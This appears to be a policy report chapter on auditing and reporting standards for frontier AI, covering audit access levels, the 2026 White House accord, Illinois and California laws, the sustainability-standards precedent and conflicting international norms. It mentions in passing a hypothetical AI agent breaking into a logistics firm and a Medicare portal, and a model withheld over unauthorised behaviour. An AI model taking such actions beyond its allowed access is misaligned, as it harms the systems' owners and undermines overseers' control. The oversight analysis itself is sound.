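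The levels matter because a narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally, or test a model and miss a tool the company adds later. Components that seem safe separately can be dangerous together, and an auditor cannot judge how well a company guards its model weights from how well it guards its public service. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, and want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

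In the earlier example of an agent that broke into a logistics firm, a level 1 auditor would probably have found nothing, because the auditor would have been testing the product while the agent was running inside the company.

A level 2 auditor might find the break-in, depending on the sample. Suppose the developer has logs of 1,000 internal runs and the auditor reads 50 at random. If the break-in shows up in one log, the auditor has a 5% chance of seeing it. If it shows up in 20, the chance is nearly two in three. With the payoffs from the last section, the penalty for withholding information would have to be more than 20 in the first case, but only a little over 1.5 in the second. Better access can make very large fines unnecessary, which helps because legislatures are often reluctant to pass them.

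If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may when they can't get the evidence they need. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, because an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient.

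### Who checks the auditors

American accountants largely supervised their own audits until the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects the audit firms and can punish them. The SEC oversees it and approves its rules. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

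In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal for a permanent board that keeps revising one set of auditing standards as the technology changes. They argue that publishing more standards can do harm, because companies end up with many inconsistent documents that they can ignore or choose between. This is a good point, but a new board could easily add one more set to ignore if nobody had to use its standards.

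Such a board would not replace a reporting standard-setter. In accounting, the IASB decides what a company must put in its accounts, and separate bodies decide how auditors should check them. For AI, one body could do both jobs, which would require fewer of the scarce experts. But nobody would then be well placed to point out that a reporting rule was impossible to audit.

A company can also commission a review voluntarily. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews.

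Compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its own framework, is separate from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. One developer might promise to have outside biologists test every model and then miss one. Another might promise to use outside experts "where appropriate" and never do so. A compliance review would fault the first developer and pass the second. A common standard could close this gap by giving the reviewer a minimum requirement that the developer did not write.

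How a review is done matters almost as much as whether it is done, because a company could claim to have had an independent review after either a minimal or a thorough one. Homewood and colleagues describe both. In the minimal version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company then announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, the firm works with specialists, examines the technical systems and breaks the framework down into individual controls that it can test. The company publishes a summary and delays some of its work until it complies in key areas.

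Companies have sensible reasons to hesitate to admit outside reviewers. Reviewers learn about security weaknesses and may leak them, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also speak less freely. Banks and cloud providers face the same risks and still admit auditors, but they usually restrict what the auditors can copy or take away.

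### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring verification by law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the act's main addition to existing rules. The act's yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the unredacted versions on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must cover whether the company has substantially complied, any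 material deviations and the quality of its internal controls, and must name the people who did the work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

How thorough the audit is depends largely on how the auditor interprets its brief. The act sets no minimum duration or depth, so a few weeks of work at level 1 might be enough. In the Senate's text, the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and model reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor could still find an unreported incident, because the company must follow its framework, which has to cover how it identifies and responds to incidents. But nobody has to ask the auditor directly whether the company reported everything it should have.

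California's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and gives the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The state's SB 53 does not require an audit, so a frontier developer can comply with it without hiring a registered auditor. The registry could support Illinois-style audits if California later requires them, and it may make incompetent auditors easier to avoid, but it can't establish how a competent auditor should judge a safety report.

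### The White House accord

The first deadline for hiring auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, not from either state. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

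The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

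The order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they will presumably help to check. This may be harmless, since an auditor can use January to learn how the company works and could even tell it that the draft standards are too vague to test. But a company could also choose an auditor first and then write standards that this auditor will find easy to approve.

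A company that misses either date faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described it as nonbinding when the dates came out. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later.

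Existing law may give it slightly more force than that. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a company announced that its auditor had found its controls sound when the auditor had found the opposite, California could seek a penalty. This clause would not apply to a company that hired no auditor and said so.

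### By what standard will the auditors judge?

Financial auditors work with one set of rules for the accounts and another for the audit. Auditors of frontier AI will start in 2027 without a settled version of either. Business Standard notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

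| Check | What the auditor compares the company with | Who wrote that | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own controls | The company | No penalty in the accord |
| Voluntary compliance review | The company's framework | The company | The company decides |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The act's duties and the company's framework | The legislature and the company | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
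| Audit as Brundage and colleagues propose it | The company's policies, regulations and industry best practice | Several bodies | Depends on the law or contract behind it |

In most of these cases, the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it said it would do. This is useful because many companies have not kept their commitments. But if two developers both passed their audits, that would not show that they were equally safe, or even that they had looked for the same dangers.

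Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules that the profession wrote for audits of financial statements. They explain how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the results, and much of that would apply to AI audits. But they don't specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough before a company can claim that its model won't assist with a biological weapon.

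Accountants have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for checking reports other than financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the auditor has to consider whether the criteria for judging the report are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent answers when using them. Many promises in safety frameworks would do badly on this test, as the vaguer White House commitments did when Wang and colleagues scored them.

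A reporting standard-setter could be useful well before any government endorsed its work. It could publish criteria precise enough for two auditors to agree on, such as what counts as an unauthorised entry, which logs a company must keep and for how long. Auditors would have a reason to use these criteria, at least to protect themselves if a client's model caused serious harm soon after an audit.

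If nobody writes such criteria soon, audit practice will take their place. The accord's auditors will have worked for a full year by the time Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, and lawyers asked what is "generally accepted" will probably look at what those auditors did. Six companies, five of which sell competing models and all of which chose their own auditors, may in effect set the standard.

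## What happened when sustainability reporting got a global standard-setter

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes rules on what companies should tell investors about climate change and other sustainability risks. It is a closer test for AI safety reporting than the accounting board, its sister at the IFRS Foundation, because political parties fight over climate disclosure but seldom over accounting rules. Dozens of countries have taken up the ISSB's standards since 2023. But several have postponed them or made them easier to avoid, and neither the EU nor the United States requires them.

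### A quick start with borrowed material

The IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board on 3 November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. At the time, companies could choose among so many voluntary sustainability frameworks that people called them an "alphabet soup". Investors, companies and the G7 and G20 governments wanted comparable reports.

The foundation built on earlier work. In 2022, it absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation, along with their staff. The Value Reporting Foundation brought the SASB Standards, which list the sustainability topics that matter to investors in each of 77 industries. The ISSB also incorporated the recommendations of an international task force on climate disclosure (the TCFD) and kept their four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

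The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, less than 20 months after its creation was announced. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate, including greenhouse gas emissions. ISO and IEC's AI management standard and the accounting board's IFRS 20 both took far longer. But the 20 months don't include years of earlier work by the ISSB's predecessors. The SASB Standards, for instance, date from 2018.

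An AI body would also have plenty of existing material to use, since developers' frameworks, the EU's Code and the OECD's questionnaire address many of the same topics. It would have more trouble than the ISSB did in persuading the organisations behind them to merge. The ISSB's predecessors were voluntary organisations that agreed to join a larger one, whereas the European Commission has little reason to give up control of the Code, and developers will keep writing their own frameworks whatever a global body does.

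The ISSB has not ended the duplication. In *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026), the Governance & Accountability Institute, a consultancy that advises companies on these reports, examined large American companies that aligned their reports with the ISSB's standards in 2025. It found that 73% of them also used the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), an older organisation that writes for a wider public.

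### Financial and double materiality

The ISSB's most disputed decision was to write its standards for investors. It kept the accounting board's test, financial materiality, under which a company reports information that could influence investors' decisions. Under impact materiality, which GRI uses, a company reports its significant effects on people and the environment even if they never affect its profits. The EU's standards apply double materiality, so a company has to report anything that meets either test.

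Suppose a clothing manufacturer with €3 billion in annual revenue legally releases a chemical from its dye works into a river. Fish stocks fall, and 400 families downstream lose half their income, or about €2 million a year between them. The company expects no fine or lawsuit, and its customers and lenders don't mind. This information wouldn't change investors' decisions, so the ISSB's standards don't require the company to disclose it. The EU's standards do, because the harm to the families is severe.

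| Fact | ISSB | EU | GRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pollution costs the families their income and the company nothing | Not required | Required | Required |
| A drought will raise the dye works' water costs by €40 million | Required | Required | Not required |

Suppose the government proposes a law that would make the company pay €150 million to clean up the river. The pollution could now affect the company's cash flow, so the ISSB's standards require it to report the risk, even though the families are no worse off than they were the year before.

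TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) argues that people exaggerate the difference between the two approaches, because harm to others can become a financial risk over time, as climate change has. But some harms never cost the company anything, and when one does, investors may learn of it years after the people it affects.

Writing for investors helped the ISSB win support. TriplePundit attributes its success partly to its credibility with investors and to governments' impression that it was neutral, neither American nor European. ESG Post's *ISSB Chair outlines path to global "nature" disclosures at Beijing Summit* reports a May 2026 speech in which the ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber, insisted that the standards "have never been about ESG", the label for environmental, social and governance investing that American conservatives often attack.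 The focus on investors had not persuaded the SEC's chair, who had urged the IFRS Foundation a few months earlier to put accounting first.

An AI standard-setter could not win support in quite the same way, because safety reports mostly concern harm to people outside the company, a subject the ISSB left out.

### A common core with local changes

The ISSB calls its standards a global baseline. A jurisdiction can require them and add rules of its own, including rules on disclosures for readers other than investors. The jurisdiction also decides whether companies must have their reports checked, because the IFRS Foundation does not require assurance.

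In principle, this lets the EU ask about the fishing families while others can still use the common core, but many governments have also removed or delayed some requirements.

| Jurisdiction | What it did |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Adopted the text unchanged but moved the compulsory start from 2027 to 2028 |
| Mexico | Kept the text and added compulsory assurance |
| Jordan | Made the climate rules compulsory from the 2026 financial year and left the rest optional |
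| Australia | Removed references to industry-specific climate measures |
| China | Added double materiality |
| Britain | Wrote its own version, which listed companies must follow or explain why they have not |
| Brazil | Replaced a compulsory rule with "comply or explain" in June 2026 |

British regulators had proposed to make most of the climate standard compulsory, but their final "comply or explain" rules let a listed company depart from any part of either standard if it gives a reason. According to Mondaq's *FCA Publishes Finalised Rules Requiring Listed Companies To Report* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority thought a compulsory rule might burden small companies too heavily and produce long reports of little use to investors. A "comply or explain" rule would be close to useless for AI incidents, because a developer that had to explain why it was not reporting a break-in would have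 to reveal the break-in.

Delay has been common too. The British rules apply to financial years from 2027, so companies will publish their first reports in 2028, about five years after the ISSB issued the standards. Nigeria's first compulsory reports are due in 2029. Oyerinde and Olatubosun (2026), in *Fourteen Months to Go*, consider the Nigerian delay realistic but warn that it could lead to another. They also note that when a standard is adopted unchanged, a bank in Lagos with much poorer data has to meet the same requirements as one in London. Small AI companies in poorer countries could face a similar problem, though most would fall below any threshold for frontier developers.

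Local versions also weaken the case for one standard, because a multinational may again need several reports. The ISSB's answer is "passporting", which means a country can have its own version for domestic companies but let foreign companies, or their local subsidiaries, file a report that follows the ISSB's original text. The SEC already does something similar with foreign companies' accounts. In the earlier example of a developer filing in three jurisdictions, passporting would keep the cost of each filing closer to 2 than to 6.

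Passporting was still largely a plan in mid-2026. At a London meeting on 1 July, regulators set up a group to work out the practical details, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026). They also discussed protecting companies from lawsuits over honest forecasts, which could encourage more useful reports. The list of attendees included no American authority, but it did include China's finance ministry and the European Commission, even though they use a different test of materiality.

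### Counting the adopters

Adoption sped up in 2026. On 1 January, 21 jurisdictions had adopted the standards (S&P Global, 2026). By 22 July, 35 had adopted them and another 11 planned to (S&P Global, *August 2026*, 2026). The IFRS Foundation's own July count of "more than 45" apparently includes jurisdictions that have only announced plans.

The 35 jurisdictions include some where companies can choose whether to use the standards. Brazil dropped its compulsory rule in the same quarter that the total rose by seven, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that more companies must report.

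In June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) announced that 36 jurisdictions had adopted or used the standards or were finalising steps towards doing so. It published full profiles of 17 whose plans were final. RegTech Analyst's *ISSB standards gain traction in global markets* reports that 14 of these had committed to full adoption, two were adopting only the climate parts and one was using some of the standards. So only 14 of the 36 had made a final decision to adopt the standards in full. Brazil was among the 17, so even a finished profile can go out of date within a year.

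Some organisations measure adoption by economic output instead. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) estimates that adopters in Asia Pacific alone account for about 47% of global GDP (Umesh, 2026, *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*). This measure can overstate the standards' reach, because GDP covers a country's whole economy, while the rules may apply only to its largest listed companies and may be voluntary even for them. The ACCA's total also includes mainland China, whose version of the standards differs from the ISSB's on materiality.

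The ACCA's research, which drew on interviews and roundtables with 44 finance professionals and other experts, also found that many companies treat sustainability reports mainly as a compliance exercise. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the finding fits the evidence on "label" adopters in accounting.

For AI, counting the developers a standard covers would be more informative than counting the countries that adopt it. A standard adopted by 40 countries with no frontier developers might cover fewer advanced models than California does on its own.

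### The EU keeps the principle but exempts companies

The EU has its own sustainability standards, which companies use under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. Amendments that took effect on 18 March 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies the directive covers, after the Commission set out to lighten the administrative burden on business. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the change into national law.

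The Commission also revised the standards themselves. The new version came into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Update October 2026* (2026). The revised standards let companies use the ISSB's industry guidance for some disclosures and count emissions by a method closer to international practice, but they keep double materiality.

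In April, EU regulators suggested that a single report could satisfy both systems, provided that information about a company's effects on others did not obscure what investors needed. Groups including a French employers' group and France's banking federation feared that financial risks would then count for more than other information. Regulators dropped the idea within weeks, according to TriplePundit.

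The EU thus kept its principle but applied it to fewer companies. A legislature could similarly weaken an AI law by raising the computing or revenue threshold without changing the required disclosures, and a global standard-setter could do little about it. Because there are only a few frontier developers, even a modest increase in the threshold could exempt several of them.

### The American retreat

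In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted climate disclosure rules for listed companies, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect. Under new leadership, the agency stopped defending the rules in court in 2025. On 29 May 2026, it proposed rescinding them, saying they were too costly and exceeded its legal authority. It also wanted to return to a "materiality-focused approach". Even rules that an investor-protection agency wrote for investors could therefore lose support as too broad.

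California has continued on its own with two laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. On 9 November 2026, a federal appeals court let the state collect figures for companies' own emissions and for emissions from the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2). But it blocked the reporting of emissions by suppliers and customers (Scope 3), and all of SB 261, while the case continues.

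The court's reasoning could matter a good deal to AI. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), the judges treated disclosure of a company's own emissions as commercial speech, which a state can more easily require. They held that the other disclosures would force companies into noncommercial speech and probably violate their constitutional right to free speech.

Developers could try the same argument against SB 53, which requires them to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. An account of how a model might contribute to a disaster looks more like a climate-risk report than an emissions figure. However, a safety report describes the developer's own product, which a court might see as ordinary commercial speech. Still, a standard-setter that wanted its rules to survive in American courts would do well to ask for facts, such as which tests the developer ran and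 the results, before opinions about the future.

Existing practice may also help. According to Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026), the court noted that about 82% of S&P 500 companies already reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Frontier AI developers were also publishing frameworks and system cards before any state required them.

Despite the federal retreat, American companies may still have to report under the ISSB's standards in countries that have adopted them, if they have a subsidiary or a stock-market listing there.

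### AI in a sustainability report

Companies that already report on sustainability risks could perhaps report on AI in the same documents. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, takes this approach. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) helps companies apply to AI the reporting standards they already use, without creating a new standard or a new definition of materiality.

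None of the main sets of sustainability standards has a topic on AI. A company that follows the ISSB's standards can report AI as a separate risk or opportunity or under another subject, and one that follows the EU's can add it as a company-specific topic. The draft makes ten recommendations under headings similar to the ISSB's. They include the board's oversight of AI, AI's effects on workers and human rights, and the measures a company uses to track its performance. The draft also suggests questions, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses.

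This could spread much faster than a separate standard, because companies and auditors know the format and no government has to pass a law. The ISSB may move in the same direction, as its staff have recommended more work on six industry standards for technology and communications, partly because of AI.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure and advises companies to combine numbers with explanation. This is sensible but leaves much up to each company. The draft lists safety measures and incident reports among the things a company might use but does not prescribe any test. It covers the whole company rather than a particular model, and it does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

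It also sets out who uses each kind of report. These ratings are Partnership on AI's general judgement, not the result of a survey.

| Document | Investors | Civil society and labour | Regulators | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Limited |
| EU sustainability statements | Primary | Primary | Primary | Relevant | Limited |
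| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary |

Safety researchers make little use of financial and sustainability reports, so moving all AI disclosure into a sustainability report would leave out some of the people best able to judge whether a model is dangerous. The move would suit investors, who make little use of incident reports.

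Timing is also a problem. In the earlier example of the break-in at a logistics firm, the developer's annual report might not mention the event until 2028, and only if the developer considered it material. The EU would probably want to know within days. The draft better suits a bank or a hospital group that wants to explain how it manages the AI it buys.

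## Where safety norms conflict and what that does to a common standard

Governments and developers disagree about which harms a safety report should cover, how much danger should create a duty to report, what the public may read, and who has the right to decide these questions. The sustainability board avoided a similar argument by writing only for investors. An AI body can't do that, but unlike a body that regulates conduct, it can require developers to disclose a fact without judging it. Two governments that would draw opposite conclusions from the same figure can still both ask for it. The disagreements do the most damage to a common standard when governments want different facts, or don't want an international body to ask for any.

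### Harmonised, club, rival and sham standards

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments with very large markets mostly decide whether international rules succeed, because companies need access to those markets. He calls these governments, mainly the United States and the EU, great powers. In his account, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other countries agree with them.

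| | Other countries want much the same | Other countries want something different |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree with each other | Harmonised standard: nearly everyone adopts one set of rules | Club standard: the great powers write the rules in a small group and press others to follow |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards: each promotes its own rules and looks for allies | Sham standard: governments sign a text that nobody monitors or enforces |

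Drezner's example of a club is international finance, where a few rich countries wrote rules and then pushed them on the rest. His example of rivalry is genetically modified food, which American regulators accepted much more readily than European regulators did.

Drezner's typology needs some adjusting for AI. China has to count as a great power, since it has both a large market and many developers. The typology also works best when each country has a single position, and the White House and California want different things. But analysts can apply it to each dispute separately, which is useful because the same governments may largely agree on biological weapons and disagree sharply on political speech.

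### Which harms count

The American state laws cover only catastrophic risk, while the EU's rules also cover manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The shorter list is defensible because regulators have few experts, and a report that covers everything may obscure the most important result. The case for a longer list is that discrimination and child abuse already hurt people, and a company that reports only on catastrophic risk can look safe while its products cause these harms.

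The British government moved towards the short list in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The White House has yet another list. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House's science and technology office, called for American rules that protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers. He also complained that a focus on "speculative risks" holds back competition.

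China's AI Safety Governance Framework overlaps with most of these lists. The second version, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers weapons misuse and loss of human control alongside discrimination and unlawful content. The US federal government raises the first two dangers with China. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are therefore the best candidates for a harmonised standard.

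No government opposes child safety, but the term covers several things, which makes a common standard harder to write. Chinese rules on generative AI require companies to keep minors from becoming addicted, while American families are suing over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. A standard could probably harmonise a narrow item, such as whether a developer checks that its model refuses to make sexual images of children, though laws against possessing such images can make testing difficult.

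Political content is the hardest case. Under technical requirements that the same Chinese committee published in February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, many of which concern politics. Suppose a model refuses 97 out of 100 questions about a banned political movement. A Chinese regulator would count that as a pass, and an American official might call it censorship. Both could accept the 97% figure in a report, but they would not agree on which questions to include. Many other governments have their own forbidden subjects, so any global standard on political content would probably only give the appearance of agreement.

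Discrimination is in between, because most countries prohibit it but define it differently. Roberts and Ziosi used fairness in language models to test whether established standards bodies can handle advanced AI. They chose 50 interviewees to be as varied as possible, including standards-writers, people at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and companies who would have to use the results. This helped balance the views of the standards-writers, who have an interest in writing more standards.

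The interviewees generally respected the standards bodies but described four difficulties: few companies adopt AI standards, some groups can't take part properly, technology changes faster than committees work, and the bodies are poorly suited to moral questions. Delegates are supposed to settle disputes on technical grounds, so one ISO report treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

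One interviewee's example shows the kind of conflict this avoids. Under a US rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, so the tool fails. The interviewee said that British equality law would make it illegal to deploy a system that followed a standard based on this rule. Roberts and Ziosi don't explain why, but a developer might have to treat applicants differently by sex to reach the ratio, which British law mostly forbids.

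Participation was unequal too. The joint ISO and IEC committee had 45 participating countries at the time of the study, but interviewees noticed that members from poorer countries often abstained. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Large companies could place experts in several national delegations and so influence more than one vote. Efforts to include more people also had a drawback, because newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions.

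Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that one case represents all of AI, and they don't report how many interviewees held each view, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. For discrimination, it suggests rival standards, with the EU and the United States each keeping its own legal test.

### How much danger is enough

Governments and companies that agree something is harmful can still disagree about when it becomes serious enough to matter. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It followed the steps in those standards, from setting criteria to finding, measuring and reducing risks.

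Under the ISO standards, a company decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences before it judges a risk. The companies' own frameworks mostly omit this step and instead describe capabilities that a model must not have without extra safeguards. Companies define these thresholds differently for the same danger, usually in words rather than numbers, and seldom explain why they chose them. It is also unclear whether a company's thresholds for hacking and biological weapons represent the same level of risk. Aviation, by contrast, has a numerical target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

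The comparison finds faults in the standards too. They are abstract, nobody designed them for frontier AI, and they define "risk" in different ways. The general ones also don't explicitly address incident reporting, which several company frameworks do. Some of the people who wrote the comparison also write standards, so they unsurprisingly want companies to learn from standards, but they are fair about the faults on both sides. A numerical target like aviation's is probably not feasible yet, because aircraft regulators have decades of data on flights and crashes, while a developer estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic has nothing comparable.

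In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Fladgate adds that the company had been weighing the model's persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. The decision may well have been right, but readers can't tell from these statements how far short the model fell or whether a competitor would have released it.

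The same problem affects incident reports. The United States and China plan to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the earlier break-in at the logistics firm if the firm were in the other country, but Chan's probably wouldn't, because the harm was small.

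Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic reporting requirement for companies. California's act probably wouldn't require a report on the logistics firm, so Washington might have nothing to pass on. If the two governments set a high threshold for reporting, Australia would have good reason to object because the intrusion into its Medicare portal might fall below it. The countries with most of the developers would then have written a standard that some of the countries whose systems the agents enter dislike.

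### A model's help to a would-be bioweapon maker

In a hypothetical example, four developers use a common template to report whether their models give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The models are equally capable, and each developer answers truthfully. Three of them run a trial in which 100 people without expert training use the model to plan a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, and experts then judge which plans would work. The fourth uses a multiple-choice test.

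| Developer | Result with the model | Comparison | Developer's own threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 plans work | 10 of 100 with the internet alone | Success triples | No |
| B | 20 of 100 plans work | 10 of 100 with the internet alone | Success rises by 5 percentage points | Yes |
| C | 20 of 100 plans work | 18 of 100 with an older AI model | Success rises by 5 percentage points | No |
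| D | 85% of quiz answers correct | None | 90% correct | No |

A and B found the same thing but gave opposite answers, because A looked at the ratio, which doubled but didn't triple, and B looked at the difference, which was 10 points. C measured what its model adds to the help people can already get from AI. This is a version of "marginal risk", which OpenAI's framework uses explicitly and others seem to imply. The approach is reasonable for a single release, but if each new model adds two points to the last, five releases in a row could add 10 points without any developer answering yes.

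A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that B has the dangerous model. B may simply have the strictest threshold.

A reporting standard can fix part of this. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for how model reports describe tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and scored the test, and how it got the model to perform at its best. The developer also reports the model's results, with human results for comparison, and explains how it reached its conclusion.

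The first version focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but the same items would improve the trials in the example. If A and B both published their counts, a reader could apply either threshold to either model and see that the two results match, and also how uncertain they are. With 100 people in each group, the usual margin of error on a 10-point increase is about 10 points, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to 20 points. Neither A nor B has established whether its model is above or below a 5-point threshold.

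C's report would still be hard to compare because it shows how people did with an older model, not how they would have done without AI. A standard could require every trial to include a group with no AI, which would cost more but would keep the baseline from rising with each release. D's quiz score of 85% can't be converted into the others' results, such as a number of workable plans, however much D discloses, because knowing facts about viruses may not make somebody able to grow one.

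STREAM also leaves the threshold to the developer. It usefully makes honest disagreement visible, but somebody else still has to decide how much help is too much.

### What the public may read

In the EU, the full model report goes to a regulator, whose experts can see details that might help an attacker if published. The American state laws rely more on public documents, which let researchers and customers check a company even if the government has no experts or doesn't want to act. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* found that companies' own frameworks left the extent of disclosure to their discretion, with some companies reserving the right to redact information for security or to protect intellectual property.

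These rival standards cause little difficulty, because a developer can write one full report and publish a shorter version of it. A common template could label each item as public, confidential or withheld, with a reason for anything withheld, so that readers would at least know what was missing. The arrangement would fail only if one government prohibited a disclosure that another required. For example, if the United States classified the results of a test on nuclear weapons, an American developer couldn't give them to the EU.

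Sharing reports between governments is more delicate. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House's account of the channel with China does not specify what information each side would provide. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An American developer that expected Beijing to read its incident report would probably leave out how its agent got past a security control, and the US government might agree with that decision. A short alert for foreign governments, separate from the full domestic report, would avoid much of the problem.

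### Who may decide

The United States has been the firmest opponent of international control of AI. Kratsios told governments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance must be local, and that putting safety and speculative risks first protects established companies and isolates developing countries. On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and for the leading countries to share information on new dangers. Later that day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports.

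American companies don't all share the president's view. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were going to the UN to ask for oversight.

China wants the UN to have a central role. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A year later, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. President Xi Jinping has said that no single country should dominate AI. These principles also suit China's interests, because its partners could support it in any body that gives each country one vote. American principles suit American interests too, since a country with most of the leading developers gains less from rules that others help to write.

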